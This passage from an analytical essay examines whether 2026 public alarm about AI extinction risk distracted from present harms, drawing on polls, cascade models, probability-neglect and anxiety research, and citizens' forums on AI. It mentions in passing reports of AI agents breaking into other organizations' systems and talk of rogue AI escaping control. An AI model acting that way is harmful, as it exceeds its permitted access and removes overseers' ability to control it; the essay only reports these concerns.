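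Silva and Oduro have a stronger argument about what safety work leaves out. Only eight of the safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none name Black communities. This is partly because most work on bias is defined as ethics rather than safety, but the same division appears in company policy. AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back, mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. With exceptions such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, these frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination. A company could therefore learn that its model systematically disadvantages Black job applicants and still comply fully with its own framework. This is a serious omission, but it was not clearly caused by talk of extinction, because companies might have left out discrimination anyway.

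Foundations kept funding work on present harms during the first alarm. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, Hanna's employer, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. But grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm, and they don't show what foundations have funded in the three years since.

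Swoboda and colleagues cite this continued funding and a 2023 analysis of Google searches as evidence against distraction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The search analysis, whose author also leaned toward the side worried about extinction, estimated how interest in other topics moved with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. The largest effect was a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, and most of the others were too small to distinguish from zero. People may have looked Bender up because of the argument about extinction, so the rise doesn't necessarily show interest in present harms such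 as wage theft.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud, and that Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill about catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them without the talk of extinction, as the hypothesis holds. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who worries about biased models will spend time cleaning the training data, which may do little to stop a model from escaping control.

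### A test of the institutional claim

The missing evidence is a comparison of similar institutions before and after a burst of extinction talk that present harms did not cause. The extinction statement of May 30, 2023, is a good candidate because a nonprofit chose the date and no particular accident prompted it. A researcher could count the hours that legislative committees and regulators spent on named harms, such as biased hiring software or driverless-car crashes, in the year before and the year after, then compare the bodies that took up extinction with similar ones that did not. The institutional version of the distraction hypothesis would be right if the first group ended up spending fewer hours on present harms than the second, after allowing for any earlier difference between them. It would be wrong if the first group spent just as many hours on present harms and took the time for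 extinction from other work.

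## Is the fear the public's own?

Legislators who take up AI often point out that voters are worried about it. How much weight this worry deserves depends partly on where it came from. If a company frightens people into demanding licenses that only a large company can afford, a legislator who votes for the licenses is serving the company, even if most voters want them. A social media feed that promotes frightening posts because they keep people reading can produce the same majority without anyone intending it. Lawmakers have more reason to heed concern that people formed from their own experience and interests, because ignoring that concern means ignoring the people themselves.

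In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described the popular will as largely "manufactured," by methods much like those of advertising. But people learn about most dangers from somebody else. Few of those who avoid asbestos have ever seen a damaged lung. A worry that starts with a doctor, a campaigner or even a company can still become a person's own, if they could check it against other sources and had a real chance to reject it. Polls can't measure that directly, but they can show whether a worry is older than the campaign that supposedly caused it, and whether people who distrust the campaigners share it.

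### Five polls and their wording

The five national polls that Hendrix collected in October 2026 all concern the speed of AI, but no two pollsters asked the same question.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
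| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% stop (12%) or slow down (43%) |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should US companies stop, slow, continue or speed up the development of powerful AI systems? | 77% stop (30%) or slow down (47%) until someone can evaluate their safety |
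| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac got the most different answers, although both asked what companies should do and they polled about a week apart. CBS asked only about speed, while Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated." That condition makes a stop sound temporary and sensible, and makes the current pace sound like skipping the safety check. The current pace was the choice of 14 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents, compared with 37 percent of CBS's. The total gap of 22 points is far too large to be sampling error, but wording may not explain all of it, since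 Quinnipiac interviews people by phone and CBS's pollster, YouGov, uses an online panel.

A politician can therefore find a poll to support almost any policy except speeding AI up. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), concluded that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, while a supporter of a moratorium could cite the 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who chose to stop it. Few people want AI to go faster, however the question is worded, and none of the five pollsters found more than 8 percent who do.

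Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published a party breakdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose that answer in the AP-NORC poll. In the Fox and Economist polls, most Republicans also said AI was moving too quickly, but only 41 percent of Republicans in the CBS poll said companies should stop or slow down. Some Republicans may dislike the pace but not want anyone to tell companies what to do about it.

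People can also like AI while thinking it is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026. Fifty-seven percent said AI was moving too fast and 2 percent said too slowly, but 44 percent were optimistic about its future development and 41 percent were pessimistic.

### Extinction, and having a say

Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. *Politico* and the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online on September 13–15, within days of the public warnings by Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. The total is 63 percent, which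 matches the figure Hammer cited as evidence of a sea change, but it falls to 37 percent without the "moderate" responses.

The Quinnipiac University Poll instead asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned," so the 73 percent total is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

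The *Politico* poll also included a forced choice about policy. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue for its benefits. The phrase "good enough" gives people who are merely tired of new AI products a reason to choose the pause.

Semafor covered another September poll, of 1,502 registered voters, in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). It reported that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, though few people would pick the billionaires when given that choice. The poll was also for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Sponsors like this have an interest in finding demand for regulation, but their polls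 aren't necessarily wrong. The AI Policy Institute, which wants AI legislation, reported in *New Polling* (2026) that 55 percent of voters in contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, which is broadly in line with what Fox found that January.

In a result unfavorable to Bores, voters in his poll ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. That same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Both results can be true because a question about AI alone gets people to think about AI, and they may answer sincerely but then vote on prices or health care. A worry ranked this low is easier for a legislator to ignore, and perhaps easier for a campaign to shift.

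### Opinion before the alarm

The warnings of September 2026 do not appear to have created the public's concern about AI, because earlier polls found similar levels of it. In both January and March, a majority thought AI was moving too fast. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This comparison is more reliable than most because the same pollster ran both surveys.

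Fear of extinction did grow over a longer period, but only among some people. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so exposure alone is a poor explanation. Perhaps liberals became more suspicious of technology companies after those companies grew closer to President Trump, or perhaps conservatives would also have become more worried if Trump had not dismissed the danger. If political leaders can shape people's alarm, they can also shape their lack of concern, a possibility that critics of manufactured fear rarely consider.

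Polling in Britain goes back further. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 percent chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in the year of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which was also ChatGPT's first full year on the market. That timing fits the view that prominent warnings affect opinion. But the fear remained in the background for most people. When Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit that autumn, 18 percent said that humanity's survival was their first thought when AI came up, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that these figures had hardly changed since YouGov last asked.

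*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Most people in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. The paper dates the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to between 2024 and 2025 in another, but both dates are before the alarm of autumn 2026.

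The researchers also described different ways AI might affect employment and asked how strictly governments should regulate it in the workplace. People wanted the strictest rules when workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit. They wanted much less regulation when AI also created new jobs. Left-leaning respondents favored stricter rules overall, but the scenarios affected answers across the political spectrum, and supporters of the radical right responded to them as much as anyone.

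These answers look more like judgments about a trade-off than general fear. People who were just frightened of AI would presumably have wanted strict rules whatever happened to jobs. But the survey is a baseline only for 2026, because people answered it after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. It also can't show whether they would have ranked job losses above extinction as a concern. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little public support for deregulation in six countries, at a time when European leaders were talking mainly about innovation.

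### How people come to agree

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a worry can spread without new evidence. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When many people repeat a claim, examples come to mind more easily, so the claim seems more plausible and still more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and added that some people join in to protect their reputations, whatever they privately think.

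An information cascade is simpler and doesn't require anyone to misjudge the evidence. Suppose that a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and that people decide one after another whether to believe it. Each person has a private clue, such as something they noticed at work, that is right two times in three. They can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

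The first person has only their own clue, so they follow it. The second person also follows their own clue, even if it disagrees with the first decision, because the evidence is then balanced. The first two decisions therefore reveal the first two clues. If those decisions match, the third person has two clues on one side and at most one on the other, so they copy the first two even if their own clue disagrees. Their copying reveals nothing new, so everyone afterward is in the same position and copies too. If the first two decisions differ, they cancel out, and the next two people start again.

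For each pair, the chances are:

- both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- one of each, so the process starts again: 4/9

A cascade starts only when a pair agrees, so the chance that it is wrong is

(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

The cascade is wrong one time in five, whereas a person who relied on their own clue would be wrong one time in three, so copying is sensible for each individual. But the group wastes nearly everything its members know, because a million people in a cascade can agree on the strength of two clues. If 101 people instead revealed their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

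Cascades may help explain why Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Sharma's post, which came between them, drew only about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Leike had been one of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers and Coxon was a junior one, so better evidence is unlikely to explain the difference. Lichtenberg mentions research suggesting that arbitrary events, such as which accounts share a post first, often start a cascade.

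The model fits the posts only loosely. Viewing a post doesn't mean believing it, and some of those 100 million views surely came from people who thought Coxon was wrong. Several of Coxon's former colleagues also backed the warning in public. Those with their own knowledge of Anthropic add evidence that a stranger sharing the post does not, although they may have formed their views in the same conversations. Most Americans were already worried about AI's pace, so copying probably explains the reach of Coxon's post better than it explains the level of public concern.

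A claim that spreads through either kind of cascade can still be true. When clues are right two times in three, four out of five information cascades end with people believing the truth. People who leave a theater because everyone else is leaving may well escape a fire. So although the number of people who repeat Coxon's warning is poor evidence for it, a critic can't refute the warning by showing that it spread through copying.

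### Did the industry impose the story?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames AI companies for the public's fear. He argues that they have set the terms of debate for years by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines. Politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to challenge technologists, he argues, so they assume that the people who build AI know best. The companies encourage this by presenting themselves as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and by treating technical progress as inevitable. In his view, the public has been "groomed" to accept the companies' warnings, and the companies now seem to believe the story themselves.

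This is a partly convincing account of the fear of extinction. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so voters have to rely on what others tell them, and in September 2026 the loudest warnings came from people who ran AI companies or had just left them. About half of Americans in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. But such warnings are older than OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man sold AI.

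Most of the public also distrusts the people who supposedly persuaded it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent held both views. Ball could answer that Amodei's warning can frighten people who don't trust him, and may even frighten them more because they think his company is reckless. That is plausible, but it is a weaker charge than the claim that people defer to the industry's genius.

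The public hasn't adopted the companies' emphasis either. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The poll followed months of reports about agents breaking into other organizations' systems, and a week or two in which rogue AI dominated the discussion.

The industry has also spent heavily arguing for lighter rules, which is hard to reconcile with a single campaign of fear. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by technology executives and investors, had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that such spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. Companies may therefore have helped spread concern by trying to defeat the candidates who expressed it.

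Public worry about jobs is more independent, though not completely so. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that in April 2026, seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. Nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That forecast also came from the industry, but workers can compare it with what they see. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, who imagined "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on Interstate 35. Theusch could be wrong about how soon that will happen, but he knows how it would affect him.

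Many people also object to AI autonomy itself, whether or not they fear extinction. In 2025, YouGov asked Britons which tasks they would never trust AI to do. Seventy-two percent said they would never let it act for them without approving each action themselves, which rules out most of what AI agents are meant to do, and 62 percent would never let it operate a vehicle without human oversight. Such answers are a poor guide to what people will do once a product is cheap and familiar. But they came a year before the 2026 incidents, so they are hard to attribute to the alarm that followed.

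Opposition to data centers is the strongest evidence of concern that the industry did not want. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup each found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Later in the year, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 percent opposed a data center in their own area, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants.

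This opposition had practical effects well before Coxon resigned. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The total includes delayed projects, some of which may still go ahead. Some of the local campaigns probably began before a national majority agreed with them. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved to pause or restrict data centers, which they had previously welcomed.

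Lichtenberg suggests that the backlash against data centers prepared people to listen to Coxon. That may be so, but Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centers was turning and reached about a hundredth as many people as Coxon did. Concern about data centers also leads to different demands than concern about autonomous AI. A resident who fears a higher electricity bill can be satisfied if the company pays for its own power, even if no one has decided what the AI agents running in the building may do without approval.

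## Do frightened citizens reason worse?

A resident can come to fear a data center without any prompting from the AI industry and still reason badly about the evidence. Critics of AI alarm base their argument on the assumption that frightened voters, and the politicians who answer to them, generally weigh drawbacks and alternatives less carefully than calm people do. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on subjects such as cancer, disease, immigration and terrorism.

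### Neglecting the odds

The critics' best-known evidence concerns how people treat probability. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that people under strong emotion "tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood." Vivid images of disaster, he wrote, can "crowd out" the thought that the disaster is improbable. This differs from the availability heuristic, which distorts people's estimates of how likely a danger is, because people who neglect probability hardly consider the likelihood.

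The main experiment comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and named the most they would pay to avoid taking part. For some, the bad outcome was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and for others it was a $20 penalty. The table shows the median answers.

| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
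|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who cared only about the average result would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of a bad outcome as to avoid a 1 percent chance. People facing the penalty offered 18 times as much, while those facing the shock offered about 1.4 times as much. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but the typical answer was about $7.

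If the prospect of AI catastrophe affects people as the shock did, a voter who puts the chance at 1 percent will demand nearly the same law as one who puts it at 50 percent. Better estimates of the danger would then do little to improve the debate.

This result calls for caution because nobody in the experiment received a shock or paid anything, and a companion experiment in the same paper failed to replicate. In the original companion experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose, 70 percent picked the kiss, compared with 35 percent when they were certain to get it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47 percent picking the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain. The failure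 doesn't refute the shock result, which concerned pain instead of pleasure, but the same theory about emotion predicted both.

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that does not depend on fear. Amounts of money are numbers, so people can easily combine a $20 loss with a 1 percent chance. An electric shock has no such number attached, and neither do most other things people care about. On this account, a calm person would also struggle to say how much less a 1 percent chance of extinction matters than a 10 percent chance, because there is no obvious figure for extinction to multiply by the probability.

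Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. To vary the emotion while keeping the outcome the same, he gave some students a plain question and told others that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful."

| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
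| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

When the risk was ten times larger, students who read the plain version offered 173 percent more, and students who read the gruesome version offered 81 percent more. Sunstein calls this difference highly suggestive but reports that it was not statistically significant. The difference also looks much smaller in dollars, since the plain group offered $123 more and the gruesome group $108 more. More clearly, neither group came close to offering ten times as much.

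Other studies that Sunstein reviews had similar results. In one, people offered about the same premium to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against a risk of 1 in 10 million, though nothing in the question was frightening. People also tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and ignore the safe ones. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. So calming people down may not make them pay attention to the odds. Some will treat the danger as zero, which is also a mistake if the danger is real and millions of people face it.

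Strong feeling does seem to worsen reasoning in some cases. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which outrages people, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. When the stated risk was identical, people found the waste far more threatening. The effect of outrage was almost as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Giving people comparisons with everyday risks reduced it only to the effect of a 2,000-fold difference.

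However, people can neglect a probability only if one is available. Sunstein accepts in a footnote that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case." Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are mostly guesses, so a voter who pays them little attention is not clearly making an error. Robotaxis, by contrast, have driven enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Someone who wants every robotaxi off the road after seeing one horrible crash is ignoring useful data. Critics of AI alarm most want to apply the charge of probability neglect to the fear of extinction, but the charge is stronger against some fears of driverless cars.

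### Anxiety as an interruption

Political scientists have also found that fear can be useful. In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment*, Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen (2000) proposed that two emotional systems guide people's political behavior. The disposition system runs on habit, so a lifelong Democrat votes for the Democrat without reading much about either candidate. The surveillance system monitors for anything new or threatening. When it detects something, the person feels anxious, stops relying on habit, pays more attention to the news and gives more weight to what they learn than to their party.

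According to *The Weight of Passion*, an explanation of the theory published by Ohio State University, the two systems work independently, so a voter can be both anxious and enthusiastic about the same candidate. The Blue Rose poll suggests that many Americans have both feelings about AI.

According to this theory, citizens think least when they are calm. People who felt no anxiety about autonomous weapons would accept whatever their preferred party said on the subject, and would probably not notice if it said nothing.

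Much of the early evidence came from surveys, which cannot easily show what causes what. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that the emotions people report may only be rationalizations of preferences they already have. A voter who already dislikes a candidate may tell a pollster that the candidate makes them anxious, even though the anxiety had no effect on their preference. Brader replied in *The Political Relevance of Emotions* (2011) that Ladd and Lenz had taken too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence.

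A German survey on AI fits the theory poorly. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Views followed ideology more closely among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. The theory predicts that anxious people rely on ideology less, so this result would contradict it if seeing AI as a risk meant feeling anxious. But people can call AI a risk without feeling anxious, and the researchers did not induce anxiety to test its effect.

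### The *Anxious Politics* experiments

For *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Kushner Gadarian made people anxious in experiments. They asked some people to write down what worried them about an issue, showed others alarming news stories, and showed others campaign advertisements. They then compared these people with a group that had received a calmer version. Because they assigned people to these groups at random, people's earlier preferences cannot explain the results, which avoids much of Ladd and Lenz's objection. The book covers public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change.

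*Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information* describes a study, run in 2007, of what anxious people read about immigration. Participants first thought about the subject, and some were asked to list their worries. They then browsed a website designed to look like an online news source, which carried threatening and non-threatening stories about immigration as well as stories on other subjects. Anxious participants were more likely to read the threatening stories, remember them and agree with them.

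Anxiety did send people to the news, as affective intelligence theory predicts, but they favored threatening stories. Choosing to read those stories can be sensible. Albertson and Gadarian point out in *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, the book's opening chapter, that bad news is an efficient way to find out whether a worry is justified and what might be done about it. Remembering and agreeing with the threatening stories is harder to defend, because it leaves readers more alarmed whether or not those stories are the accurate ones.

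The economist W. Kip Viscusi found a similar tendency in how people handle disagreement. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, people received conflicting estimates of a risk from government and industry, and they gave more weight to the higher estimate, whichever source it came from. Viscusi called this irrational, though Price would presumably call it caution, since wrongly dismissing a grave danger can do more harm than wrongly fearing it. Either way, a public that hears AI researchers disagree will tend to move toward the more frightening views.

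Anxiety also changed whom people trusted. *Don't Worry, Be Trusting?*, the chapter on trust, argues that frightened people turn to particular people who seem able to deal with the threat, such as health officials during a disease outbreak, rather than trusting the government more in general. They may trust an official less if they think that official caused the problem. When the parties disagree about who is to blame, people tend to look to the party with the better reputation on the issue.

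This explains how alarm could hand power to experts, a complaint that otherwise rests mostly on the rhetoric of the people raising the alarm. It also suggests that AI companies are in an odd position, because they know more about their own systems than anyone else but are also the source of the danger. Most Americans distrust the leaders of these companies, so the public seems to have given more weight to blame than to expertise. Government scientists or independent testers are more likely to gain from the public's anxiety, if people have heard of them.

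The policy results are the most troubling for anyone who wants to rely on public concern. Anxious people gave more support to measures that promised protection, including some that restricted other people's rights. Which measures they supported depended on what leaders offered. Albertson and Gadarian note that anxiety does not always help the political right. Days after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spanish voters elected the Socialists, who had promised to withdraw troops from Iraq. In the United States after September 11, leaders mostly presented war as the way to stay safe, and voters heard few prominent alternatives.

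An anxious public is easiest to lead when one remedy dominates and few leaders dissent. In autumn 2026, by contrast, leaders' advice ranged from dismissing the danger to banning superintelligence. Frightened voters who wanted protection still had to choose whose advice to follow, and the disagreement gave them some reason to think about that choice.

Albertson and Gadarian also cite a model by Arthur Lupia and Jesse Menning in which politicians can benefit from raising false alarms when citizens cannot find out later that the alarm was false. This is easiest with threats that are distant, abstract or ambiguous. Debates about AI are vulnerable because the threat of extinction is all three. If a law meant to prevent extinction passes and humanity survives, nobody will know whether the law was necessary. Voters get much better feedback about robotaxis. If a city bans them for a year and the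 number of crashes does not change, residents can see that and complain.

### Anger and fatalism

Polls about AI usually ask how concerned people are, but "very concerned" can describe several states of mind. In the psychology that Albertson and Gadarian use, people feel anxious and want to know more when a situation seems threatening, uncertain and out of their control. They feel angry when they are already sure what is blocking them and can blame somebody for it.

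Fear and anger seem to have different effects on what people do with evidence. In *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* (2008), Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues expected anxiety, but not anger, to lead people to seek political information and learn from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and a colleague proposed that anger numbs people to risk and makes them feel certain and in control, and Lerner predicted that fear does the opposite.

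A threat can also provoke fear and anger at once. Heterodox Academy describes a 2019 paper by Marcus and colleagues that criticizes earlier research for assuming that threats produce only fear. Pavlos Vasilopoulos, Marcus and two colleagues studied French voters after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and found that anger was associated with voting for the far right, while fear was associated with voting against it. The result for fear seems at odds with the finding that anxiety increases support for harsh protective measures. Perhaps anxious people want safety from whichever politicians seem competent to provide it, and the far right in France did not seem competent to them.

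Much of the feeling about AI in 2026 looks more like anger than fear. Residents who fought data centers knew which company was coming and what it might do to their electricity bills. If they were mainly angry, affective intelligence theory gives less reason to expect that they read widely before the county meeting. They could still be right about the bills, and anger can help get people to the meeting.

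Fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will make a difference, is worse for deliberation than either emotion. Albertson and Gadarian acknowledge that people who feel unable to deal with a danger may cope by avoiding information about it. Fatalism was common in Britain's dialogue on self-driving vehicles, and Senator Blumenthal was fatalistic about a pause in AI development. A warning that makes catastrophe sound inevitable could therefore discourage the careful thought that a milder warning would prompt. An investor who says that nobody can stop AI and that resisting it is pointless could have the same effect.

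These experiments measure what people do alone, within minutes of reading something alarming. Democratic decisions usually allow more time and involve other people, but discussion doesn't always reduce fear. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing a very small risk, even when most of what they heard was reassuring, perhaps because talking about a danger makes it easier to picture. Sandman and colleagues, however, found that people's fear of a small risk fell considerably when a neutral source they trusted compared it with other risks and talked it through with them.

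### What citizens' forums on AI have found

A citizens' forum tries to provide such a source. Organizers choose the participants, commission balanced briefings, bring in experts who disagree, and use moderators to stop a few people from dominating. In a deliberative poll, the form Stanford uses, participants also answer the same questions before and after, and researchers can compare their answers with those of people who did not take part.

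Two British juries show the effect of this most clearly, although they met in 2019, well before the current alarm. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and health researchers in Manchester wanted to know whether people would accept a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions. They convened juries of 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester for five days each, choosing jurors to reflect the wider population. The jurors heard from expert witnesses before considering four uses of AI. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy to explanation. For shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation program, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy.

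The jurors had worked out where an unexplained AI decision would bother them, rather than simply becoming more or less afraid of AI. A poll asking whether AI decisions should have to be explained would have missed this. Most people would probably have said yes, and a regulator who acted on that answer might have forced hospitals to use a less accurate test for strokes. The Information Commissioner's Office drew on the jurors' conclusions when it and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance in 2020 on explaining AI decisions.

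Stanford held its first large forum on generative AI in October 2023, during the first wave of alarm. Meta paid for it, and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part online. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive effect. Majorities also found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and to use earlier conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

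Both answers were conditional, as were those from Stanford's forum on AI agents two years later. Experiments on autonomous weapons have also found that people's opposition depends on the circumstances. A specific condition, such as requiring AI agents to get approval before they move money, is more useful to a designer than a statement that agents are frightening.

Smaller panels had more freedom to choose their subject. The campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI in London during the week of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its eleven members, chosen by lot to reflect the diversity of the population, attended public talks and debates about AI and questioned some of the speakers. They recommended a global body to govern AI, a role for citizens in British decisions about it, public education, and a safety net for people whose lives AI disrupts. Eleven people are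 too few for a before-and-after poll to mean much, but the members heard constant talk of catastrophe that week and still asked mainly for institutions and practical help.

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, it chose 60 residents by lot for a citizens' panel on AI. They met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote down how they wanted the EU to handle the technology. The panel had a government sponsor, which the People's Panel lacked, but it met after negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act, the most important law on European AI policy, the previous December.

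Across these forums, people's concerns mostly became more specific. They worried about particular uses and asked for particular safeguards, as participants had in the dialogue on self-driving vehicles. This fits neither the hope that information will calm everybody down nor Sunstein's evidence that discussion alone makes people more afraid. The forums are weaker evidence about how afraid people were, because a participant can become less worried about chatbots in general and more worried about one in a hospital, and a single measure of concern would show almost no change.

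Participants in these forums showed good sense more often than they influenced decisions. The British regulator asked its juries a question it needed answered for guidance it was already writing. But Meta and the other companies that worked with Stanford could take whatever advice suited their plans, and Connected by Data could not make ministers reply to its panel. If people learn that their conclusions have no effect, the next forum may struggle to overcome fatalism, however good its briefings are.

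The people who attend these events also differ from an alarmed electorate. When organizers choose participants by lot, usually only a few in every hundred people invited accept. Organizers can correct for age, sex and education, but it is much harder to correct for willingness to give up three weekends to discuss AI. Someone furious at technology companies may distrust a forum that Meta paid for and stay away, and a fatalist has no reason to go. Participants also know that someone will listen to them, at least until the report is finished, so they have more reason to study the subject than a voter whose vote is one among millions.

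All of these forums met before September 2026, so they cannot show how people would have deliberated in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Cambridge review board is a closer comparison because it met during a public alarm, but the city manager had kept committed supporters and opponents off it.

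## What alarm did to the rules for driverless cars and autonomous weapons

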